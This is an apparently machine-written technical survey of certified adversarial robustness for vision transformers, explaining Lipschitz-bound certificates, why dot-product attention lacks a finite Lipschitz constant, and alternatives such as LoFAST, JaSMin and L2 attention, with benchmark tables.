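# Certified and Lipschitz-Constrained Training of Vision Transformers

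## Robustness certificates and the parts of a vision transformer

An image classifier computes a score for each possible class and predicts the class with the highest score. A robustness certificate for an image is a proof that no change to it below a stated size can alter the prediction. Researchers can train convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition, to give useful certificates on common benchmarks. Doing the same with transformers, the design behind most large vision models today, has been much harder. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten years of work on one family of methods and knew of no transformer whose certificates are as strong as those of convolutional models.

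### Adversarial perturbations and how to measure them

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described such changes in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimizer to search for the smallest change that would make a network output a wrong class they had chosen. For every network and every image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. Random noise is a poor test for this weakness. On handwritten digits, about half of the answers were still correct when random noise made the images barely readable, but none were correct under deliberate changes about one sixteenth as strong.

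Any guarantee about "small" changes to an image depends on how their size is measured. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perturbation δ is a list of changes to these numbers. Its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (ordinary straight-line distance). Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among its entries. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore allows every colour value to move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps at once. An ℓ2 limit of 36/255 allows one value to move by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a step each.

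*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that an ℓ2 ball and an ℓ∞ ball of equal volume share almost none of that volume when the number of dimensions is large. The choice of norm therefore matters, because a defence built for one may offer little protection in the other. A guarantee in one norm does imply a guarantee in the other, but a much weaker one. On CIFAR-10, a certificate for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 implies one for an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.65/255.

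### Why surviving attacks is not proof

A classifier is robust at an input x, for a perturbation radius ε, if it gives every input within distance ε of x the same prediction as x. A certificate is a radius for which a computation on the network has proved this. A certified prediction can still be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a cat for a dog, the certificate guarantees only that it will make the same mistake on every image within that radius.

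The standard measure is therefore certified accuracy at ε, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certificate of at least ε. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) calls it certified robust accuracy, or CRA. In that paper's comparison, BRONet, a convolutional network from 2025, gets 81.6% of CIFAR-10 test images right. Its certified accuracy is 70.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 42.5% at 108/255.

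Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a particular attack. The true share of images that are both correctly classified and robust is at least the certified accuracy, which a tighter proof could raise, and at most the empirical robust accuracy, which a stronger attack could lower.

Some defences that withstood standard attacks have later been broken. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without proofs that had been accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the error fastest. Seven of the nine defences did well only because their gradients were missing, random or numerically useless, which made the standard attacks fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.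 They worked around this, for example by substituting a smooth approximation for a non-differentiable step when computing the gradient, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images, held up better. One such network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, but that figure reflects only the attacks they ran, and proving robustness requires ruling out every perturbation within the radius.

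A model can also be easy to certify without being robust. Brau and colleagues point out that a linear classifier is trivial to certify, since a short formula gives the distance from any input to the decision boundary. If those distances are tiny, the certificates are exact but nearly useless, because they cover only tiny perturbations.

### From a Lipschitz bound to a certificate

The simplest certificate rests on the Lipschitz constant. For a function F this is the smallest number L such that, for all inputs x and x′,

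‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) note in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that computing a neural network's exact constant is NP-hard, so practitioners use a Lipschitz bound, a number provably at least as large as the constant. A certificate computed from the bound is still valid, but its radius is smaller.

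Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived the ℓ2 certificate from this definition. Let F(x) be the list of class scores, and let the margin M be the difference between the highest score and the next highest. A perturbation of ℓ2 size ε moves the list of scores by some vector v of length at most L·ε. To change the prediction, v has to close the gap between the winning class and some rival. The most efficient way to do so is to lower the winner and raise the rival by equal amounts, L·ε/√2 each, which narrows the gap by √2·L·ε. (This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to two entries of v.) As long as √2·L·ε is smaller than M, no rival can catch up, and so

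certified radius = M / (√2 · L).

If a classifier's two highest scores are 3.1 and 1.7 and its Lipschitz bound is 2, the margin is 1.4 and the certified radius is 1.4 / (√2 × 2), or about 0.49. This is because the prediction can't change until the two scores meet. The smallest change that makes them meet moves each score by 0.7, to 2.4, which is a distance of √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99. The network at most doubles distances, so the input has to move by at least half as much. The usual test radius of 36/255, about 0.141, is well below 0.49, so the image counts towards certified accuracy at 36/255 if the predicted class is correct.

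If a network's bound holds in the ℓ∞ norm, the divisor is 2L instead of √2·L, because both scores can then change by the full amount the bound allows. When the last layer is linear, one can bound each score difference separately, using the distance between the two classes' weight vectors and a Lipschitz bound for the rest of the network. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this form in their experiments.

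A large margin gives a large certified radius only if L is small. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so the radius doesn't change. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer convolutional network, had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, one whose output never changes by more than its input does, had a certified radius of about 0.24. For this reason, most designs fix L at 1 and use training to enlarge the margin.

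### The customary test radii

The ℓ2 radius of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose it to give an ℓ2 ball roughly the volume of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The paper used the conversion ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, where d is the number of input dimensions. This gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but about 63/255 if d counts all three colour values per pixel. The derivation is therefore slightly shaky, and the figure is useful mainly as a shared convention.

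Work on randomized smoothing, the third route described below, tests larger radii. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), for instance, reports CIFAR-10 results at ℓ2 radii from 0.25 to 2.25. Attack-based evaluations have their own customary radii, and *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) uses a typical pair.

| Norm | Radius | Images | Typical use |
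|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | Lipschitz certificates |
| ℓ2 | 0.25 to 2.25 | CIFAR-10 | Randomized smoothing |
| ℓ2 | 36/255 | ImageNet | Lipschitz certificates |
| ℓ2 | 1 | ImageNet | Randomized smoothing, some Lipschitz work |
| ℓ2 | 0.5 | CIFAR-10 | Attacks |
| ℓ∞ | 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | Attacks |

The same radius is a weaker requirement for a larger image. ImageNet, the standard large benchmark, has photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common resolution of 224 × 224, each photograph contains 150,528 numbers. An ℓ2 change of size 1, spread evenly, moves each number by about 0.66 of a brightness step, almost exactly as much as a change of size 36/255 does on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a change of size 36/255 spread evenly moves each number by less than a tenth of a step. It is therefore hard to compare certified accuracies at different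 radii or on images of different sizes.

### The composition rule

A deep network is a chain of layers, and the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants bounds the constant of the whole chain. If one layer can double a distance and the next can triple it, the two together can enlarge it at most sixfold. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. Common activation functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, have a constant of 1. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, the sum of the branches' constants gives the bound. These rules make it easy to compute a bound for an entire network from the constants of its parts.

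Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants always gives a valid bound, but often one that is far too large, because it treats all the layers as if they stretched the same direction most. For example, if one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, each has spectral norm 10 and the product is 100. But the two layers together return the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1.

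In trained networks the excess builds up with depth. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, a convolutional network, and none exceeded 11. Their product is about 793,000, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of about 0.000009. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the product bound and the largest sensitivity measured on data. With a bound this large, the method can't prove anything useful about the network, but that doesn't mean the network is fragile.

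Training can close much of the gap. On a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that the bound was about 40 times too large. They then trained the same design with a loss that subtracts the required margin, √2·L·ε, from the lead of the correct class, so that training favored predictions that could be certified. This reduced the overestimate to a factor of about 1.4 and raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Later designs build networks from orthogonal layers, which preserve ℓ2 length exactly. Every factor in the product is then 1, and the product bound is exact for the stacked linear layers.

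Programs usually estimate a spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues recount a case in which a published certifier labeled 98.42% of a digit test set robust even though adversarial examples existed within the stated radius.

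### Three routes to a certificate

Of the certification methods, Lipschitz bounds need the least computation at inference. The bound is a single number for the whole network, computed once, and each certificate then takes one ordinary run of the classifier and a division. The network is harder to design, because every layer needs a small, known Lipschitz constant and the network must still reach good accuracy. These certificates are mostly for the ℓ2 norm.

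Bound propagation takes the set of all permitted perturbed versions of one image and computes, layer by layer, a region that contains every output the network could produce from them. The prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class. The method suits the ℓ∞ norm well because an ℓ∞ ball is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input value. Exact verification is infeasible for networks of interesting size (the problem is NP-complete even for plain ReLU networks), so practical methods enclose the true region in a larger and simpler one, and they certify fewer images as this enclosure gets looser.

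Randomized smoothing doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it can be applied to large existing models, including transformers. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. The resulting prediction provably stays the same within an ℓ2 radius that grows with the noise level and the size of the majority. However, each certificate requires many runs of the model, holds only with high probability, and applies to the majority vote rather than the original classifier.

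### Inside a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT, by adapting a text transformer to images with as few changes as possible. The running example here is the paper's smallest version, ViT-Base, with an input of 224 × 224 pixels. It has 12 blocks and 86 million parameters.

*Patch embedding.* The model first cuts the image into square patches of 16 × 16 pixels. An image of height H and width W with patches of side P gives N = HW/P² patches, here 196. Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of width D, called a token. For ViT-Base, D is also 768. The model adds a learned position vector to each token to preserve information about where its patch came from. It also puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front, making 197 tokens in total.

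The tokens then pass through the blocks. With z for the full set of tokens, one block computes

z′ = z + Attention(LayerNorm(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LayerNorm(z′))

and hands z″ to the next block.

*LayerNorm* processes each token separately, subtracting the mean of its entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and applying a learned scale and shift. The division makes certification harder because the divisor is close to zero when a token's entries are nearly equal, which amplifies small differences.

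*Attention* is the only step that moves information between tokens. Three learned matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The model takes the inner product of each query with each key, divides it by a constant, and converts the results into weights with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes the weights for each query sum to 1. The new content of a token is the weighted average of all the values. With Q, K and V for the stacked queries, keys and values, and D_h for the width of a query,

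A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √D_h), output = A V.

ViT-Base runs 12 dot-product attention heads in parallel. Each head has queries of width 64 and its own 197 × 197 table of attention weights, and a further matrix combines the heads' outputs.

*The MLP* (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. One linear layer expands the token from 768 to 3,072 numbers, and a second reduces it back to 768. GELU acts between the two layers. It is a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies each number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that number.

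*Residual additions* are the "z +" and "z′ +" in the two formulas. They carry the input of each step forward unchanged, which makes deep networks easier to train, but they increase the Lipschitz bound under the rule for sums. If a branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the sum of the branch and its input has a bound of 2. ViT-Base contains 24 residual additions, so even if every branch had a constant of 1, the bound for the whole stack would be 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million.

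*The classification head* comes last. The model applies a final LayerNorm to the class token, discards the other tokens, and uses a linear layer to map the normalized class token to one score per class. The margin in the certificate formula is the difference between two of these scores.

Much of a vision transformer would pose no special difficulty for a robustness certificate, since the patch embedding, the MLP's two matrices and the head are linear maps with spectral norms. The model differs from a convolutional network mainly in how it mixes information across the image. A convolution combines each point with its neighbours, using the same small grid of weights everywhere, whereas attention can combine any two patches from the first block onwards. Training has to discover which combinations are useful, and that takes data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that ViT-Large reached 76.5%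 accuracy on ImageNet when trained on ImageNet alone, and 87.1% after pretraining on 303 million images.

The more important difference for certification is that a convolution's weights are fixed once training ends. A convolution can be written as a matrix W, so a perturbation δ changes its output by exactly Wδ for any image, and the spectral norm of W bounds the layer's sensitivity on all of them. Attention computes its mixing weights A from the tokens, so a perturbation changes both the values and the weights that average them. The effect of a change in the weights depends on how far apart the values are. The layer's sensitivity therefore varies with the image, and dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

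## Why standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm, for any nonzero query, key, value and output matrices. With one such layer in the network, the composition rule gives no finite bound L, so the simplest certificate, the margin formula, certifies nothing. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026), which adapts a noise-based certificate from convolutional networks to transformers, still names this as the first obstacle.

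### The proof, with three tokens

The value and output matrices apply fixed linear maps, so Kim and colleagues set them aside and studied the weighted average itself. In the simplest version each token is a single number, and token i gives token j a weight proportional to exp(w · xᵢ · xⱼ), where w combines the query and key weights. If xᵢ is zero, all of these products are zero and token i attends equally to all N tokens. The derivative of its output with respect to xᵢ is then

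1/N + w · Var(x₁, …, x_N).

The variance measures how far apart the tokens are, and over unrestricted inputs it can be as large as one likes.

Three tokens are enough to show where the variance comes from. Let them be 0, a and −a, and let all the weights in the layer be 1. If the first token moves from 0 to a tiny value t, its scores for the three tokens become t², ta and −ta. To first order, softmax turns these into the attention weights 1/3, (1 + ta)/3 and (1 − ta)/3. The output of the first token is the weighted average

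t/3 + a(1 + ta)/3 − a(1 − ta)/3 = t · (1/3 + 2a²/3).

The derivative is therefore 1/3 + 2a²/3. It is 67 when a is 10 and about 6,667 when a is 100, so no single number L is large enough for every a. The a is squared because, when a is larger, moving the first token changes the distant tokens' weights more, and each unit of weight change also moves the average further.

The output always lies between the smallest and largest of the three tokens because it is their weighted average, but it can change steeply within that range. With a = 10, moving the first token from −0.3 to 0.3 moves its output from about −9.5 to 9.5, almost the full range. With larger a, a smaller move of the token is enough to take the output across almost the full range.

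Kim and colleagues also showed that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't make the Lipschitz constant finite. They proposed replacing standard self-attention with L2 attention, which computes its weights from distances between tokens and has a finite constant.

### Bounded inputs and the number of tokens

The theorem doesn't rule out a finite Lipschitz constant for images, because pixel values have a limited range. Dot-product attention is continuously differentiable, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded box. But the constant depends on the size of the box. If the tokens in the example can take any value between −R and R, the constant is at least 1/3 + 2R²/3.

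Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can get. For one attention head and n tokens, each of length at most R, they proved that

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n).

Here ‖ · ‖ is the spectral norm, V is the value matrix, and A is the product of the query and key matrices divided by the square root of the head's width. For a fixed R, the bound grows like √n.

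The √n comes from the case where all n tokens put their entire attention weight on the same token. If that token moves by δ and V is the identity, all n outputs move by δ, so the ℓ2 norm of the combined change is √n · δ. With the 197 tokens of ViT-Base, attention would amplify the change 14 times even with the attention weights fixed.

Some inputs reach this rate, up to a constant factor, as long as n is at most 1 + exp(2R²γ), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. Castin and colleagues found R²γ to be on the order of 100 to 1,000 in the language models BERT and GPT-2, so the condition holds for any sequence one could feed them. For astronomically long sequences, a different bound applies, which doesn't depend on n but grows exponentially with R². The inputs that reach the rate have unevenly placed tokens. In one construction, a single token lies at distance R from the origin and all the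 others lie together at half that distance. When all n tokens are identical and V is the identity, the local constant is 1 for any n. On text passages of up to 100 tokens, the local constant of BERT's attention layers grew roughly like the fourth root of n, more slowly than the worst case.

A vision transformer with a fixed image size always has the same number of tokens, whereas a language model has to handle texts of different lengths. For ViT-Base, √n is a factor of only 14, and the R² in the bound matters more.

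### What LayerNorm changes

LayerNorm, which comes directly before attention, fixes the size of the tokens. If its learned scale is 1 and its learned shift is 0, every token leaves it with length √d, where d is the token's width. For ViT-Base that is √768, or about 27.7. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, calls this a "magnitude reset": even a token of length one million comes out at ordinary size. R therefore depends only on LayerNorm's parameters, however deep in the network the layer is. (LayerNorm has an unbounded gain of its own, which a certificate must deal with separately.)

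LayerNorm bounds the variance in the proof but still allows the configuration that the proof relies on. Each head in ViT-Base projects a 768-dimensional token to a 64-dimensional query, so a token can have full length after LayerNorm and still have a query of zero. The token then attends equally to all tokens, and its output can change sharply when its query changes.

The upper bound is also large. For a ViT-Base head whose query, key and value matrices all have spectral norm 1, R² is 768, ‖A‖ is at most 1/8 and n is 197, so the bound of Castin and colleagues is about 4,700. The product of the bounds for twelve such layers is about 10⁴⁴, even with only one head per layer and no residual additions. Castin and colleagues suggest dividing the output of attention in vision transformers by their bound, since n is fixed there. In this example, the layer would then contribute almost nothing compared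 with the residual path.

Part of the excess comes from the choice of norm. Emadi measures a change to the tokens by the largest change in any one of them instead of combining all the changes. In that norm, averaging can't amplify a change, so the √n disappears. For the same ViT-Base head, Emadi's bound is 193. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) gives the best bound of the √n type, which is about 2,700, or 14 times as large. An ℓ2 certificate can use Emadi's norm because no token changes by more than all of them combined, and the classification head reads only the class token. But nearly all of the 193 comes from R², which changing the norm doesn't remove.

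### How sensitive softmax is

Softmax itself is not to blame for the missing constant. Its sensitivity is described by its Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every attention weight with respect to every score. If p is the list of weights, the Jacobian is

J = diag(p) − p pᵀ.

Raising the score of token i raises its own weight at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers the weight of each other token j at the rate pᵢpⱼ. These rates, with the second taken as negative, are the entries of the softmax Jacobian J. The variance in Kim and colleagues' proof is xᵀJx, where x is the list of tokens. J stays small whatever the scores are, but the product can grow because x multiplies J on both sides.

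Many papers have assumed that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and one gave 1/4. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the smallest valid constant is 1/2 in every ℓp norm, and Luo and colleagues confirm the ℓ2 value with a separate proof. In Nair's proof, the absolute values in row i of the softmax Jacobian J add up to 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is at most 1/2. J is symmetric, so the same bound holds for its columns, and a standard inequality then bounds the ℓp norm of J by 1/2 for every p.

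In the ℓ2 norm, softmax's local Lipschitz constant comes closest to its upper bound of 1/2 when two tokens share nearly all of the attention weight equally. Nair perturbed the attention scores of three sizes of vision transformer on 100 images from each of two datasets, and the ratio of output change to input change never exceeded 1/2. In GPT-2 the ratio reached 0.4999, so no noticeably smaller constant holds for all inputs, and a tighter bound has to use the actual weights.

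### A bound that depends on where attention goes

Yudin and colleagues derived such a bound. Let p₁ and p₂ be the largest and second largest weights that a token gives out. They proved that the spectral norm of J is at most

g = p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂).

g is 0 when one token receives all the weight, 1/2 when two tokens receive half each, and 1/197 when all 197 tokens receive equal weight. Softmax is thus least sensitive, in the ℓ2 norm, when attention is fully concentrated or spread evenly across all tokens. On attention patterns from ViT-Large, g overestimated the true norm by 3.5% on average, whereas an estimate based on the row sums in Nair's proof was 85% too high.

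For a whole head, the bound on the local sensitivity at a set of tokens X is

‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2 · ‖X‖² · ‖A‖ · max ‖J‖),

where P is the table of attention weights and the maximum runs over its rows. ‖P‖ accounts for changes in the values under fixed weights, and the rest accounts for changes in the weights. Evenly spread attention helps less than the small g suggests, because ‖X‖² can itself grow in proportion to the number of tokens.

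The tokens 0, 10 and −10 show how much a bound can be tightened by accounting for the attention pattern. The layer's true sensitivity at these tokens is about 67, and the bound of Yudin and colleagues is 134. The bound of Castin and colleagues, which has to cover every set of three tokens up to size 10, is about 625. An earlier local bound from *SpecFormer* (2024), which grows with n(n + 1), is 4,800. Yudin and colleagues report that their bound was also the tightest on ViT-Large.

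However, their formula gives a bound at a single point, and certifying a radius requires the largest value of that bound over every input within the radius. The attention weights can change completely within that radius. If the first token is 1 instead of 0, it gives almost all its weight to the token at 10, and the formula yields about 1.5. Moving the first token by 1 brings it back to 0, where the sensitivity is 67.

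Emadi reached a less favourable view of attention patterns by measuring softmax's sensitivity as the total weight that can move when every score changes by up to a fixed amount. The worst case depends on how evenly the weights can be split into two groups. Evenly spread attention is maximally sensitive by this measure, since an attacker can raise half of the scores and lower the other half. In models with 774 million parameters, attention stayed close to maximum sensitivity throughout training. We therefore can't rely on ordinary training to make attention less sensitive when certifying a model.

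### JaSMin: smoother but not certified

Yudin and colleagues turned their bound into a training penalty called JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization). For each head, it takes the logarithm of the largest g across tokens and adds it to the training loss with a small weight. This pushes attention towards patterns that are either nearly uniform or concentrated on one token. A second version penalizes the ratio between g and the same expression computed from the k-th largest weight, which favours spreading attention evenly over at least k tokens.

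They fine-tuned ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and attacked it at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

| Training | Unperturbed images | PGD, 4 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.05% | 27.47% | 2.10% |
| JaSMin, first version | 88.83% | 32.58% | 3.62% |
| JaSMin, ratio with k = 10 | 91.08% | 30.29% | 2.45% |

PGD repeatedly follows the gradient to find a harmful perturbation, and AutoAttack combines several stronger attacks. JaSMin also lowered the network's average sensitivity, measured at each test image on the part of the network after the patch embedding.

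The penalty makes the network smoother at the images where someone measures it, but this isn't a certificate because it proves nothing about the points around those images. Yudin and colleagues report no certified accuracy. The AutoAttack results also show that no later proof could give the best JaSMin model in the table a certified accuracy above 3.62% at this radius.

The JaSMin penalty may not make training easier. Yudin and colleagues show that the gradients for the query and key matrices shrink towards zero when attention is nearly uniform or nearly concentrated on one token, and the first version of the penalty favors these patterns.

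### Certifying unmodified attention around one image

*Fine-grained Local Sensitivity Analysis of Standard Dot-Product Self-Attention* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) certifies networks that use the standard attention formula. It finds a number δ such that the output moves by at most δ when the input X moves by at most ε. This requires less than a local Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the outputs can differ, relative to the distance between the inputs, for any two inputs near X. A certificate only needs to compare each perturbed input with X. As with a Lipschitz bound, the prediction is safe if the margin at X exceeds √2 · δ.

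Their method, LoFAST, splits the change in a layer's output into two parts:

- *Changed values, old weights.* With the attention weights held at their values for the original image, the layer is linear. Its worst case is a largest singular value, which a program can compute without any slack in the formula.
- *Changed weights.* LoFAST limits how far the scores can move, passes this through the Lipschitz constant of softmax, and multiplies by the size of the values. Havens and colleagues used a constant of 1 for softmax, so Nair's result would halve this part.

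The program applies this layer by layer, using the δ of each layer as the ε of the next. It takes the weights and tokens needed at each step from an ordinary forward pass on the unperturbed image.

When the tokens are small, the LoFAST bound is very tight. For a single attention layer with its residual addition and an input change of size 0.1, an attack moved the output by 0.286, and the LoFAST upper bound was 0.294. The *SpecFormer* bound for the same layer was 197. When the tokens are large, the term from changes in the attention weights dominates, and the LoFAST bound becomes loose too.

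To keep the tokens small, Havens and colleagues had to change much of the network around the attention formula. They replaced LayerNorm with a projection that shortens any token above a set length, and added another projection to length 1 before each attention head. They made the patch embedding and the MLPs 1-Lipschitz, and held the spectral norms of the value and output matrices to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Tighter limits reduce δ but also reduce the margins, and at 0.25 the networks lost accuracy on unperturbed images. A pretrained vision transformer meets none of these conditions, so the method can't certify one without modification.

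The task was image classification with ℓ2 perturbations, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits. Havens and colleagues compared LoFAST with α,β-CROWN, a general verifier based on bound propagation, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using small transformers with tokens of width 128. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent, with a dash for each run that failed, mostly because of numerical overflow.

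| Layers | Method | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | LoFAST | 29.1 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 0.055 |
| 3 | α,β-CROWN | 41.2 | 14.1 | – | 6.7 |
| 4 | LoFAST | 28.9 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 0.077 |
| 4 | α,β-CROWN | 42.9 | – | – | 13.3 |
| 5 | LoFAST | 27.6 | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.094 |
| 5 | α,β-CROWN | 44.7 | – | – | 20.4 |

LoFAST is more than 100 times faster than α,β-CROWN, but α,β-CROWN certifies more images at the smallest radius. They also succeed on different images. Running LoFAST first and α,β-CROWN on the remaining images raised a three-layer network's certified accuracy at radius 0.05 from 14.35% to 20.03% on CIFAR-10, and from 27.45% to 29.51% on SVHN. In a smaller experiment, Havens and colleagues also certified a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative, but only against changes to the word vectors, which don't correspond to actual changes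 of wording.

These results show that transformers with standard attention can be certified, but the guarantees are weak. At the largest radius in the table, 0.1 (about 26/255), the best of these transformers has a certified accuracy of 3.0%, while the convolutional BRONet reaches 70.6% at the larger, customary radius of 36/255. Certified accuracy also falls with depth, because each layer enlarges the region that the next one has to cover. At a radius of 0.05, LoFAST's certified accuracy fell from 16.0% with three layers to 8.3% with five, and ViT-Base has twelve blocks.

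## Attention layers with a proven Lipschitz bound

Researchers have also changed the attention formula so that a Lipschitz bound is known in advance, either for every input or for every input of limited size. For a certificate to be useful, the bound has to be small and cover a change to all the patches of an image at once. Brau and colleagues judge that Lipschitz transformers have so far been better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.

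### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues followed their impossibility proof with a replacement layer that compares tokens by distance. If each token is a row vector x, the attention weight that token i gives to token j is proportional to

exp(−‖xᵢW_Q − xⱼW_K‖² / √D_h),

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and D_h is again the width of the head. A token attends most to the tokens whose keys lie close to its query. The impossibility proof relies on a token that attends equally to all others, however distant they are, whereas in L2 attention the weight falls off very quickly with distance.

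Switching from dot-product to L2 attention adds almost no computing time. Since ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² − 2a·b + ‖b‖², a program can compute the same table of inner products and add the squared lengths. In a five-layer language model, one pass through the training data took 110 seconds with dot-product attention and 108 seconds with the Lipschitz form of L2 attention.

Using distances alone doesn't give a finite Lipschitz constant, however. Suppose each token is a single number, its key is that number, and its query is twice that number. If one token is t and another is 3t, the first token's query is 2t, halfway between the two keys, so it gives both tokens equal weight however large t is. Moving the first token slightly then shifts the weight sharply towards one of the two values, which are 2t apart. If t is 10 and the scores are unscaled, the output moves about 300 times as far as the token, and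 this factor grows with t².

Kim and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen whenever the key matrix has full rank and differs from the query matrix. They therefore use one matrix for both. Each token's query then equals its own key, so the distance between them is zero, and another token at (scaled) distance r receives at most exp(−r²) times the weight that the first token gives itself. The product r² · exp(−r²) never exceeds 0.37, so distant tokens can no longer cause large changes.

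This restriction also limits what the layer can compute. A token's distance to itself is zero, the smallest possible, so it can't give another token more weight than it gives itself. It therefore can't ignore its own content and copy that of a single other patch, as it can in dot-product attention.

### The size of the L2 bound

The proof depends on how far a token is from the tokens it attends to. Take the squared distances from token i to all tokens, measured between their scaled queries, and average them using the attention weights. Let c be the largest value this average can take. A distant token adds a large distance but receives little weight, so the worst case is a compromise in which all the other n − 1 tokens lie at the same squared distance, 1 + c. Substituting this into the average gives

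c · exp(c + 1) = n − 1.

The solution grows more slowly than the logarithm of n. For the 197 tokens of ViT-Base, c is about 3.1.

For a layer with several heads, Kim and colleagues proved the ℓ2 bound

L ≤ √(n/D_h) · (4c + 1) · √(Σ ‖W_Q‖² ‖W_V‖²) · ‖W_O‖,

where the sum runs over the heads, W_V is a head's value matrix and W_O is the matrix that combines the heads. The proof also needs each head to multiply its output by W_Q W_Qᵀ/√D_h, which the next matrices can partly compensate for.

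If every matrix has spectral norm 1, this bound is about 24 for one head of ViT-Base's size and 82 for a layer with twelve heads. The comparable bounds for one dot-product head placed after LayerNorm were about 4,700 and 2,700, so the L2 attention bound is much smaller, and it holds for tokens of any size. Part of the reduction comes from the extra multiplication, which shrinks the output at least eightfold in this example. Scaling the output back up by eight would raise the bound for one head to 190.

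A bound of 82 is still large for certification. If all the other layers of a classifier were 1-Lipschitz, a single such attention layer would turn a margin of 10 into a certified radius of 0.086, below the customary 36/255 (0.141). Twelve such layers would have a product bound of about 10²³, even without residual additions. The bound also grows with the number of tokens. If the patches were 8 pixels wide instead of 16, the image would have 785 tokens including the class token, and the bound for one head would rise from 24 to 63.

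In the ℓ∞ norm the factor √n disappears, and the part of the bound that depends on n is 4c + 1/√D_h, or 12.7 for ViT-Base. But the largest absolute row sums replace the spectral norms, and they can be much larger. Kim and colleagues tested how tight this bound is by searching for the most sensitive inputs with between 100 and 1,000 tokens of width 1. The sensitivities they found were lower than the bound but grew with n at almost the same rate, which suggests that the layer's actual Lipschitz constant also grows with n.

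### What L2 attention costs in accuracy

Kim and colleagues tested the layer on predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table gives the test loss (lower is better) for models trained with a fixed learning rate.

| Attention | 2 layers | 10 layers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 1.061 | 1.025 | 1.017 (8 layers) |
| L2, equal query and key matrices | 1.168 | 1.019 | 1.008 (12 layers) |
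| L2, divided by its ℓ∞ bound | 1.246 | 1.072 | 1.029 (16 layers) |

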